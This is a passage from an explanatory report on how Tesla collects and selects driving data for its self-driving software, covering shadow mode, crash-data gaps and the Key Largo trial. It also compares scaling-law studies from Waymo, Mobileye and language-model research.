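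Zheng and Tian report that Tesla then added 14,000 similar videos to the training set. They quote the presenters as calling the network's judgement "already pretty accurate" afterwards, and mention a demonstration video in which colours marked the stopped cars. They give no error rate from before or after the change, so the size of the gain is unclear. The videos came from the fleet or from simulation, so it is even harder to tell how much of the gain came from real driving.

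Cars parked near junctions are common, so a large fleet can easily collect 14,000 clips of them. For a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles, the FSD fleet would need a century to collect that many, even if the cars captured every encounter, or 32 years if manual driving in the United States were included. Fewer clips might have been enough for the parked cars, but Tesla would have had to train on smaller samples and compare the results to show that.

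### The data engine for end-to-end driving

An end-to-end network uses the driver's own steering and braking as its labels, so Tesla no longer has to label every object before the car can learn to drive. Tesla still trains the network to identify objects and road edges as additional outputs. But the network now learns the right response from a recording of an unusual situation only if the driver handled it well.

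The way Tesla selects clips has changed less. In 2025, Elluswamy listed explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. Karpathy had described all of these by 2021. Elluswamy added that engineers need the same tools to build a balanced set of tests, a task he called extremely important but "very tedious work".

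His main evidence for the method was a video from a highway. The car in front spins away from the Tesla's path, hits a barrier and bounces back into the lane. The Tesla brakes fairly firmly, at about 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reaches the barrier. A program that simply extended the other car's current motion would have predicted that it would leave the lane. The video shows that the software can react to an indirect danger, but one success doesn't show how often it does so, or how many similar recordings the training set contained.

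In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described a growing database of rare situations on which Tesla keeps testing its software. In one old case, the car passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. When engineers re-created the scene in a simulator, newer software gave the pedestrian more room. Tests like this should guard against what Elluswamy called the "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one error causes another.

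Elluswamy also said that Tesla had no Chinese data when it first shipped the software in China, and he showed the software reversing a car a long way up a mountain road to let another car pass. If this is typical, the network copes with many situations that no trigger was set to detect, and Tesla doesn't need to collect examples of each one. But he was showing customers' videos of the software doing well, which can't show how often it failed on the same roads.

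### From encounters to usable clips

The steps between meeting a situation and having something to train on form a chain of probabilities:

usable clips = encounters × chance of triggering × chance of upload × chance of correct labelling

With invented but plausible values, 100 encounters give 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9 usable clips. The 0.2 is the share of encounters a classifier would catch if it ran 40% of the time, as the patent's rotation allows, and recognized half of what passed in front of the cameras during that time.

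If Tesla doubled the chance of triggering, it would get 18 clips instead of nine. Doubling the fleet would achieve the same gain but cost much more. Perfect labelling alone would raise the nine clips to only ten. A once-in-10-billion-mile situation, which the FSD fleet meets about 1.4 times a year, would yield one usable clip every eight years. In Koopman's example, if fixing an error takes ten recordings, the fleet now has to meet the situation about 111 times.

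The average can also hide conditions in which the trigger never fires. Suppose 50 of the 100 encounters happen in daylight, where the trigger fires 40% of the time, and 50 at dusk, where it never fires. The overall chance is still 0.2 and Tesla still receives nine clips, but all of them show daylight. Ten times as many cars would send 90 clips from daylight and none from dusk. The previous section's estimate of how many configurations a fleet covers is an upper limit, because the trigger may fire more often in the configurations that the network already handles best.

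### Triggers for what the network misses

A Tesla owner who posts on the Tesla Motors Club forum as S4WRXTTCS asked how anyone can write a trigger for something the car can't detect. This objection applies to the patent's classifier because it depends on features from the driving network. If those features are the same for a white trailer and a bright sky, no choice of weights will separate the two. But the features often contain information that the final output lacks. A network may fail to detect a trailer even though its earlier layers responded to the wheels, and a classifier trained on a few hundred similar failures could recognize that response.

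According to Karpathy's patent, a classifier trained on so few examples may miss an object seen from an unfamiliar angle. If enough cars report something at the same place, though, Tesla can tell every car nearby to send its recording, whatever score the classifier gives. This use of location should work for debris on a slip road but, like the 2016 whitelist, it can't help with a truck crossing the road.

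Human drivers can reveal what the software misses, because a person may brake for a trailer that the software hasn't detected at all. But takeovers are a noisy signal. One driver, S4WRXTTCS, estimated that more than half of his had nothing to do with an error and happened simply because he wanted to drive. And if the driver doesn't react either, there is no signal to record.

Inconsistent output over time can reveal a miss without any help from the driver. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* described a pickup truck that looked like a fence. While it was moving, the network identified it as a truck. After it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the network stopped treating it as something that could move. Since the object itself had not changed, a program that compares the earlier and later outputs can flag the moment. Tesla's solution was a network that estimates which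 parts of the surrounding space are filled, without having to identify what fills them. Its output could also serve as a trigger when a space in the road is filled but no recognized object accounts for it. Neither check helps with an object that leaves no trace in either network's output.

Engineers could also search for images by describing them in words. Some networks are trained on captioned pictures and can score how well an image fits a written phrase such as "trailer across the road at dusk". An engineer would not need a hundred examples to start a search, which helps with situations that Tesla has recorded only once or twice. But someone still has to write the phrase, and the network has to represent the trailer well enough to match it to the phrase.

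Asked at the conference in 2021 whether Tesla could generate its triggers automatically, Karpathy called the idea "very tricky", TechTalks reports. General triggers exist, but he said they do not correctly represent the ways the network fails. He described the difficulty of tunnels as "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit". A team can do that for 221 kinds of situation, but if the number of rare situations is anything like Koopman's 100,000, nearly all of them depend on the general triggers that Karpathy considered inadequate.

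Tesla's tests may not expose what the triggers miss, because engineers also use triggers to find the clips for those tests. A situation that never sets off a trigger will be missing from both the training set and the tests, so a new network can pass every test and still get that situation wrong.

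## What shadow mode and crash reports can miss

Drivers' actions and crashes can both expose an error that no engineer thought to look for. In a post that NHTSA reproduced in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years and that its fleet covers this distance every 3.5 minutes. Tesla concluded that FSD could react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". That is about 206 million miles a day, more than five times what the FSD fleet drives now, so people must have driven most of those miles themselves. Tesla's claim therefore relies heavily on human drivers. Shadow mode is supposed to make these miles useful by revealing where the software would have gone wrong.

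### Predictions and planned actions

Shadow mode makes two kinds of comparison. One checks a prediction against what happens next, as with Karpathy's network that predicts when vehicles will cut in. The result doesn't depend on how well the Tesla's owner drives, and the test is fair because the network doesn't control the car and so can't influence the other vehicle.

Checking predictions against what happens next becomes a less fair test once the network affects the driving. If a car slows down whenever its software predicts that another car will cut in, it opens a gap, and a driver who was only drifting towards the line may take it. The prediction then comes true partly because the car acted on it. Whether or not the network affects the driving, the software has to detect a vehicle before it can predict what that vehicle will do, so a vehicle it never detects produces no failed prediction.

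The other comparison is between what the software plans to do and what the driver does, as in Tesla's example of the parked car at a junction. It can find almost any kind of mistake, but because it treats the driver as the standard, it misses mistakes that the driver and the software both make.

| Driver | Software | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Usually no difference |
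| Right | Wrong | A difference, if the error changes the planned action |
| Wrong | Right | A difference, with the wrong action as the reference |
| Wrong | Wrong | Usually no difference, unless a crash or near miss follows |

Shadow mode works best when an alert driver brakes for a trailer that the software has ignored. The driver's action clearly differs from the software's, and a large fleet should record many such cases.

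Most objects near a road don't require the driver to do anything, so the software can miss them without any visible effect on its plan. Suppose it misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out so that the driver has to brake. If the two are unrelated, the software will miss 1,000 out of a million pedestrians. Only about one of those misses will show up as a difference in braking, even though the other 999 could have served as early warnings.

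If the driver runs a stop sign and the software would have stopped, the car records a difference, but the difference alone doesn't show who was right. A person or another program has to judge that before Tesla trains on the clip. Many differences involve no mistake, as when one good driver waits behind a stopped van and another goes round it.

Shadow mode compares the software's decisions with the driver's, so it shows nothing when both miss a hazard. This would be rare if people and software failed independently, but some conditions are hard for both. Suppose each misses one hazard in 1,000 in clear conditions and one in ten in glare, and a tenth of all hazards occur in glare. The software then misses about 109 hazards in every 10,000. The driver also misses about ten of those, nearly all in glare. Shadow mode could still catch the other 99 if they required the driver to act. The ten it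 misses are the most dangerous, because a supervising driver would not have prevented those crashes either.

### When the software is driving

Musk said in 2019 that the network learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off, CleanTechnica reported. But when Autopilot is on, the owner is not driving independently. An alert owner who takes over still gives Tesla useful information, but one who does nothing appears to agree with the software, even if he is looking at his phone.

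NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 135 incidents in which the car's data showed how the driver had responded. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78%, the driver either didn't steer or steered less than a second before impact. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which the agency could measure how long the hazard was visible, an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. These drivers had passed the attention checks that Tesla used before a recall in December 2023.

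The sample consists of crashes, so it largely leaves out drivers who took over in time, and we can't use it to estimate what share of the software's dangerous errors go uncorrected. It does show that in many of the worst cases there was no human action to compare with the software's until it was too late.

A timely takeover has a different drawback because it cuts the event short. If a driver brakes four seconds before reaching a trailer, nobody finds out whether the software would have braked with three seconds left. Tesla learns that the driver was worried, but has to work out separately whether the car would have crashed.

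### Why a recording can't show the consequences

Engineers call a test open-loop if it uses recorded driving that can't react to the software. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) used one to evaluate a planning program, measuring the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over the next one, two and three seconds. A small distance means the program plans a path close to the human's for those three seconds. Shadow mode makes much the same comparison live. It has the same weakness, because the human driver keeps returning the car to a sensible position whatever the software plans.

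Suppose the software steers slightly wrong, so that the car would drift five centimetres sideways every second. If shadow mode compares it with the driver one second at a time, the error never exceeds five centimetres and the software looks very accurate. If the software steered alone and never corrected the error, the car would be a metre off after 20 seconds, enough to cross the line in a normal lane. The software might well correct itself, but shadow mode can't show whether it would, because the driver never lets the car get that far out of position.

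Shadow mode can be just as misleading about braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second), 90 metres from a trailer across the road. The driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops after 70 metres. The software would have reacted one second later. By then the driver has slowed the car to 23 metres per second with 64 metres left, and the software, braking at the same rate, would need 44 metres to stop. The comparison therefore shows the software braking a little late but with room to spare. If the software had been driving, the car would still have been travelling at 65 miles an hour when it began to brake, 61 metres from the trailer, and would have hit it at about 23 miles an hour.

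Engineers can calculate the outcome here because the trailer doesn't respond to the car, but other traffic does. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) went a step beyond open-loop testing by letting the software's plan move its own car, in 0.2-second steps for ten seconds, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The paper lists this replay as a major limitation. If the software slows down more than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may run into the software's car, although a real driver would have braked. Replay also can't show a crash caused by somebody reacting badly to what the software does.

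### Waymo's "false summit"

Waymo, a competitor, argues more broadly against relying on miles driven with a person at the wheel. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". Waymo argues that driverless operation reveals new situations that humans or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

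It gives no examples of such situations, but a supervising driver might press the accelerator when the car hesitates at a junction, or not use FSD in a car park where it has struggled before. The trip goes well, and the recording contains at most a brief human input. A driverless car would have had to resolve the situation itself or stop and block the road.

Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of driverless experience. Waymo's post also doesn't compare the faults the company found with and without a person at the wheel, which would be the most useful evidence.

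Waymo also has a data engine. A program called the Critic looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week. Waymo then automatically labels the useful recordings, retrains its models and tests them in simulation. Waymo and Tesla disagree mainly about which miles are worth collecting.

Tesla's best reply starts from the fact that its software is always running in millions of customers' cars, an approach Karpathy called "very incremental" in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*. When FSD is engaged, its actions have real consequences until the driver takes over, so these miles avoid much of the open-loop problem. Tesla also has about 85 times as many of these miles as Waymo has driverless miles. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles would have come up about twice in Waymo's 200 million, while the FSD fleet would encounter it about 139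 times a year. Even if supervising drivers hid nine out of ten of the software's failures, Tesla could still see about 14 a year.

This reply is strong for failures that drivers hide by chance. It is much weaker if drivers always take over in the same situation, such as when a fire engine blocks the lane, because more supervised miles won't show how the software would get out of it. A company could address this by supervising for as long as takeovers remain informative and then removing the driver in a limited area, but it would still need driverless miles to find the failures that takeovers had hidden.

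### Crashes that don't reach Tesla

A crash can expose an error that both the driver and the software missed, but only if Tesla finds out about it. According to NHTSA, a car can send crash data automatically if it has a mobile connection and the antenna survives. Even then, Tesla "largely" received data only for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device. These devices include airbags, seat-belt pretensioners (which pull the belt tight) and a mechanism in the bonnet that protects pedestrians. The agency found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 set off an airbag.

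That percentage suggests that most crashes the police record would not reach Tesla automatically. The share Tesla misses may not be exactly 82%, because the percentage covers all makes of car and a pretensioner can fire without an airbag. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telemetry had missed, and said the gaps affected even severe crashes.

The selection is also poor for training. Airbags respond mainly to how abruptly the car slows down, which has little to do with how bad the software's mistake was. Hitting a pedestrian barely slows a two-tonne car. At a 2025 trial in Miami, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the statistician Mendel Singer about a Tesla on Autopilot that hits a toddler without setting off an airbag or pretensioner. He agreed that Tesla would not count this as a crash in its published safety figures, according to trial notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot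 Crash Trial* (2025).

The jury also heard from Akshay Phatak, an Autopilot engineer at Tesla, that the company kept no record of crashes per mile driven with Autopilot engaged before March 2018. Musk had presented shadow mode 17 months earlier as a source of statistical evidence for regulators. Tesla may have been collecting shadow-mode comparisons all that time, but it lacked the most direct way to check whether they corresponded to fewer crashes.

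Other carmakers have similar gaps, often worse ones. Most of the competitors that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes two crashes involving Ford cars that killed three people in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It found that Ford's system doesn't transmit airbag deployment, and recommended that regulators require cars with such systems to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Tesla probably knows about a larger share of its crashes than most of its rivals do, but it also needs better data to support its claim about learning from rare events.

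### The recording from Key Largo

The Miami trial concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S and looked away from the road to pick up his phone. The car ran off the end of the road at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

Within about three minutes, the car packed its video and sensor data into a file and sent it to Tesla, according to trial transcripts cited in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion.

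Four years later, Tesla could not find the file. Tesla's system normally unpacks such a file, spreads its contents across several servers and indexes them by the identity of the car's computer and by the trip, according to Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla said it had searched by both and found nothing, and it concluded that the car had never sent the complete file. In late 2024 the plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it.

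The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but did not find sufficient evidence that it had acted deliberately. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". We can't tell from one lost file how often this happens, but an engineer searching the same indexes for this crash to use in training would not have found it either.

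The recovered data also shows why crashes need careful labelling. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet its planned path went straight through the parked SUV. The plaintiffs said the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 350 feet in about four seconds and 170 feet in less than two. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) adds that the car had detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable area but neither alerted the driver nor braked automatically.

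More pictures of parked SUVs would probably have done little to prevent this crash, because the failure lay at least partly in what the software did with an object it had already detected. A Tesla representative testified that automatic emergency braking, as it worked in 2019, would not activate in a collision at a T-junction. But Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and awarded $243 million against it. Bloom later refused to set the verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026), and Tesla has appealed.

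### Late reports and missing labels

Even when Tesla knows about a crash, it may not know whether FSD was on. Tesla described these "data and labeling limitations" to NHTSA. Without consistent labels, Tesla can't reliably group these crashes by cause or tell whether an update has reduced them. Labeling crashes can be difficult even with good access to data. In its earlier Autopilot investigation, NHTSA had to set aside 131 of 956 crashes as indeterminate.

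Reports have also arrived late. Federal rules generally give manufacturers one or five days to report a crash after learning of it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 Tesla reports that the agency considered potentially late, many for crashes several months earlier. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA also asked Tesla about faulty communication modules in the cars and about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but Tesla might never have passed on.

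Such delays can hold up fixes. A fatal FSD crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on the update to the software that detects impaired cameras. Tesla may have known about the crash earlier, and the timing doesn't prove that the report prompted the work. But if the report did prompt it, Tesla's cars drove for those seven months with a weakness that the crash had already revealed.

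In July 2026 NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla had used to train and test that software, and how often the software had failed to detect these conditions. The answers could show whether Tesla had the recordings it needed in this case. The public has much less information. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that federal crash records are so heavily redacted that it is unclear how much outsiders can learn from them.

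## How perception errors fall as training data grows

When a useful recording does reach Tesla with the right label, the benefit depends partly on how much the network has already learned. Researchers who train the same kind of network on larger and larger collections often find a scaling law:

error ≈ constant × D^(−a)

D is the amount of training data and a is the scaling exponent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data, a multiple that rises steeply as a gets smaller. The table starts from the FSD fleet's 17.1 billion miles and adds 38 million a day, on the assumption that useful recordings grow in proportion to miles.

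| Scaling exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Time for the FSD fleet to collect it | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 3.7 years | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 5.7 years | 316 times |
| 0.28 | 12 times | 13 years | 3,700 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 1,260 years | 10 billion times |

Many researchers add a floor to the formula:

error ≈ E + B × D^(−a)

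E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Some of it comes from events no network can predict, such as the driver ahead turning without signalling. The rest may come from poor labels, missing sensors or a network that is too small. Once the error is close to E, more data helps very little, even if the exponent is large.

The error in these formulas is usually the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, averaged over all examples. Training works by reducing the loss.

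### Waymo's test of perception

The most direct evidence about perception comes from Waymo. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. The training set had more than 50 million examples, each from a different ten-second stretch of driving, drawn from 169,000 hours recorded in more than ten American cities. Assuming a speed of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's FSD fleet accumulates that much driving in just over three hours, but Waymo kept and labelled its recordings.

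Researchers trained networks of five sizes, from 25 million to 483 million parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), on collections ranging from 3.2 million to 51.2 million examples. More data reduced the loss for every network size. For a given amount of computing, training a smaller network on more data worked better than training a larger one on less. The largest network set a new record on Waymo's public detection benchmark.

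But each doubling of the data removed a smaller fraction of the error than the one before, so the STELLAR curves flattened on a graph with logarithmic axes. A scaling law without a floor is a straight line on such a graph, because each doubling removes the same fraction. Language models come close to this over a wide range.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most of the labels came from an auto-labelling program, so its quality limited what the networks could learn. Driving data is also redundant, even when every example comes from a different stretch of road. The team did not test these explanations separately. If redundancy is the main problem, Tesla can reduce it by choosing more unusual clips, but if the auto-labels are the problem, more cars will not help, because the same program would label their recordings too.

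One comparison suggests that human labels matter a great deal. A network with 96 million parameters scored 66.8 out of 100 when trained only on the public benchmark's own small collection. Training it first on the 50 million mostly auto-labelled examples raised the score to 71.5, and a further stage on 600,000 human-labelled segments raised it to 75.7. The human-labelled segments therefore added almost as much as a collection about 80 times larger, even though they came second, when improvement is normally harder.

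The results may not apply to Tesla's cameras. Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In one test, a network fine-tuned on lidar alone scored 74.9, and adding cameras raised the score only to 75.7. A network with only cameras must estimate distances from images, and its errors could fall faster or slower as data grows.

The data curves also show average loss, which is a poor measure of performance on rare hazards. Waymo did test less common objects, including strollers, animals and traffic cones, but in those tests it varied the size of the network, not the amount of data. On a set of rare and difficult cases, the network with 483 million parameters made 25% fewer errors than the one with 96 million. A car's computer limits how large a network it can run, but Waymo partly got around that limit by training its smallest network to imitate the largest,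 which raised the small network's benchmark score by 4.7% over training on human labels alone.

### Predicting and planning a path

Several other studies measure how well networks predict or plan movement, but we can't infer from their results how quickly perception improves. There is one right answer to whether a trailer is across the road, but a driver approaching it may reasonably brake early, brake late or change lanes. A network can also detect an object correctly and still plan badly around it, as the Key Largo crash suggests.

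Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, come closest to Tesla's approach. They trained a network to turn the image from one front camera, the car's speed and the intended manoeuvre into a path for the next three seconds. The training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the one before, and the data came from more than ten countries.

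The distance between the planned and actual position after three seconds fell with an exponent of about 0.4 above a floor. Two other measures of path error gave nearly the same exponent. By the table above, 0.4 is fairly good, but the network was already close to its floor. With the error on the smallest collection set to 1, the fitted formula is

error ≈ 0.543 + 1.358 × D^(−0.396)

where D is in hours. At 8,192 hours the second term is only about 0.038, so unlimited data could remove at most 6.6% of the remaining error. The team estimated that a 1% improvement would take another 4,000 hours, and a 5% improvement another 273,000. Even these figures may be too low. When the team fitted a curve to the smaller collections, it predicted that about 4,800 hours would be enough to reach the accuracy that actually took 8,192.

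A fleet the size of Tesla's drives a combined 273,000 hours in about five hours, so the amount of driving is not the obstacle here. The error floor matters more, and it can be lowered, because it was partly a limit of the network rather than the data. A larger image network, which raised the total from 18 million parameters to 31 million, reached the smaller network's best accuracy with only about 3,000 hours of driving.

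Naumann and colleagues also tested the networks closed-loop, letting them steer a simulated car on two highway routes with little traffic. The average distance before the car left the road rose with up to 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at about one kilometre, while the open-loop error kept falling as the data grew another 32-fold. Neither a larger planning module nor altered training images removed the plateau. It probably arose partly because the networks had learned from cars in sensible positions and had few examples of how to recover after drifting. But software that leaves an almost empty highway about every kilometre drives very poorly, so the plateau may be weak evidence about software that is already competent.

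Waymo obtained a more hopeful result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. The team trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each network received a description of the scene, including the positions of nearby road users, and predicted everyone's movements for the next 11 seconds.

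In Waymo's results, loss fell as a power of total computing, again with a floor. This differs from Naumann's measure because the networks and the data grew together. Waymo's fitted exponents, 0.63 for network size and 0.44 for data, mean that the best use of ten times as much computing is a network about 4.3 times larger, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same computing budget, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. That supports Tesla's view that driving networks benefit from very large datasets.

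In Waymo's closed-loop test, failures also became less common as the computing budget grew. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a 30-second simulated trip as a failure if the car collided with something or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so some failures were not dangerous. They caution that their range of computing budgets was too narrow to establish a scaling law.

The two teams may have got different closed-loop results partly because of perception. Naumann's network learned from real camera images and then had to interpret simulated ones. Waymo's network received a list of objects, which looks much the same in a simulator as on a road. Waymo's test therefore avoids the mismatch between real and simulated images, but it also leaves out perception errors, such as failing to detect a trailer.

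The Waymo study also supports Tesla's case by showing that networks can learn to drive from watching other vehicles. Ten miles of watching were as useful as two or three miles of the recording car's own driving. All of these observations came from Waymo's cars, so the ratio could be worse for other recordings, but a Tesla in traffic can still collect examples from many drivers at once.

### What the networks learned about other vehicles

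In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside driving networks to see whether they had learned to anticipate danger, which a falling collision rate doesn't show. They trained a small network to imitate human driving on between 100 and 80,000 nine-second scenes, then let it drive in a simulator on scenes it hadn't seen.

A network trained to imitate driving hit another vehicle in 18.3% of cases with 100 training scenes and 7.3% with 5,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.23. The rate dipped to 6.0% with 20,000 scenes but was back at 7.3% with 80,000. The network had only 1.4 million parameters throughout, so a larger one might have continued to improve. A network of similar size that learned by trial and error in the simulator had a collision rate of 2.3% with 10,000 scenes. Changing how the network learned therefore achieved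 more than adding scenes for it to imitate.

Jeon and colleagues then used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal numbers, to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. As the training data grew, the imitating network got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it still did not clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those that were moving away. Before a collision, the probe's signal concentrated around the simulated car only in the last second, which is usually too late to avoid a crash.

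When the researchers altered the network's internal prediction of where another vehicle would go, its own planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases. This suggests that in many of the failures, the network could probably have planned a better path if it had recognized the important vehicle sooner. Training on more scenes had reduced the average collision rate, but the network still did not always identify which vehicle was important.

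The training task can also change how much a network gains from the same data. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained large networks on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million video frames. When a network learned only to copy the driver's path, going from 700,000 frames to 70 million reduced its average path error by 4%, from 1.54 metres to 1.48. When it also learned to predict images of the scene, the same increase reduced the error by 34%, from 1.60 metres to 1.06.

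That contrast was much weaker in a second type of network. Its path error fell by about 22% without image prediction and 21% with it, although image prediction reduced collisions at the largest scale. The test set had only 100 scenarios. A flat curve may mean that the network is learning too little from each frame, but predicting images does not always solve the problem.

### Mobileye's argument about rare cases

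Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that common driving can interfere with learning about rare situations. If a case makes up a share p of the training examples, the network encounters it about pT times in T training steps. If the correct answer is always the same, each encounter pushes the relevant connection in the same direction, and the pushes add up to a signal of about pT.

Nearly all the other steps show common scenes, many of which allow more than one sensible action. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Even a network that has learned these odds perfectly gets a push towards "left" from one recording and towards "right" from the next. Because the pushes partly cancel, T of them add up to about √T. Only a fraction of each push, about 1/√d, affects the connection that matters for the rare case, where d is the number of dimensions in the network's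 input. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and

signal ÷ noise ≈ pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes

T ≈ 1/(d p²)

training steps. A case that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data. By then the network will have encountered it pT = 1/(dp) times. With p at one in ten million and d at 1,000, that is 10,000 encounters. If d were ten million, one would be enough. The noise adds to the difficulty only when p is smaller than 1/d, which makes it important to know what d would be in a real driving network.

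To get a scaling law, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the tail from the estimate of missing mass, in which the kind with rank i has a probability of about i^(−b) and all rarer kinds together have a probability ε of about i^(1−b). Solving for i and putting it into i^(−b) shows that the most common kind still to be learned has a probability of about

p ≈ ε^(b/(b−1))

Substituting this into the formula for T gives

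T ≈ 1/(d × ε^(2b/(b−1))), and so ε ≈ constant × T^(−(b−1)/(2b))

This exponent is half the one for missing mass. When b = 2, the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. When b = 1.25, the exponent is 1/10, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data.

The mathematics describes a network with a single hidden layer that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua constructed for their argument. Nine out of ten training examples are common cases, each randomly given one of two labels. The rare cases have fixed labels that are unrelated to one another, so learning about a mattress on the road could never help with a sofa. Real networks do apply some of what they learn from one case to similar cases. The essay includes no experiment, and its claim that deeper networks would do even worse is a conjecture.

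Real driving is also less ambiguous than a coin toss. On an empty, straight road, nearly every driver does the same thing. If only one common example in a hundred had a random label, the data needed would fall about a hundredfold. The exponent would stay the same, so progress would still slow down, but the error would be lower for any given amount of data. Removing most of the common examples before training has a similar effect, and resembles Liu and Feng's remedy of concentrating on critical examples.

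The argument also applies more strongly to planning than to perception. Two drivers may respond differently to a trailer, but both would agree that it is a trailer. A perception network trained on clean labels avoids most of this noise, although auto-labelling errors can bring some of it back. Tesla's end-to-end network is more exposed to it because it learns largely from what drivers did. Mobileye sells a competing approach, and the essay ends by presenting Meteor as the company's way around the problem.

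### The "Chinchilla" exponent

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use evidence from language models to support their claim that errors fall slowly as data grows. By their account of the "Chinchilla law", error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 0.1. They calculate that, at that rate, reducing an error from 1% to 0.01% would take 10^20 times the data.

Chinchilla is a language model that researchers built to test how best to divide computing between a larger network and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced it, uses a formula with a floor and separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of words or word fragments D. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the fitted values:

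loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The exponent for data is 0.28, nearly three times the limit in Mobileye's essay. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the original fit was faulty, partly because the fitting program had stopped too soon. But a separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a higher exponent, about 0.35 for both data and model size.

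The lower figure may come from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who in 2020 reported a data exponent of about 0.095 using a formula without a floor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Chinchilla exponents come from a different formula and have different values. Including the floor in the error also makes progress look slower. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion word fragments of training data, doubling the data reduces the total loss by only about 1.5%, but the part of the loss that depends on data by 18%.

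With an exponent of 0.28, Mobileye's hundredfold reduction in error would take about 14 million times the data. That is still impossible for a fleet that has already driven 17 billion miles, so Mobileye's practical warning still holds. The corrected exponent matters more for the estimated shape of the tail. Mobileye chose b = 1.25 to make its formula match an exponent of 0.1. Matching 0.28 instead gives b ≈ 2.3, a much lighter tail, for which halving the missing mass would take about 3.4 times the data instead of 32 times. This removes the main support for a tail as heavy as Mobileye describes, but it doesn't show that the driving tail is light, because the match still relies on language models.

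### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy, who left Tesla in 2022, gave a different rule in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called progress a "march of nines". Software has one nine if it works 90% of the time, two at 99%, and three at 99.9%. In his view, "every single nine is a constant amount of work". He guessed that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there, and said more remained.

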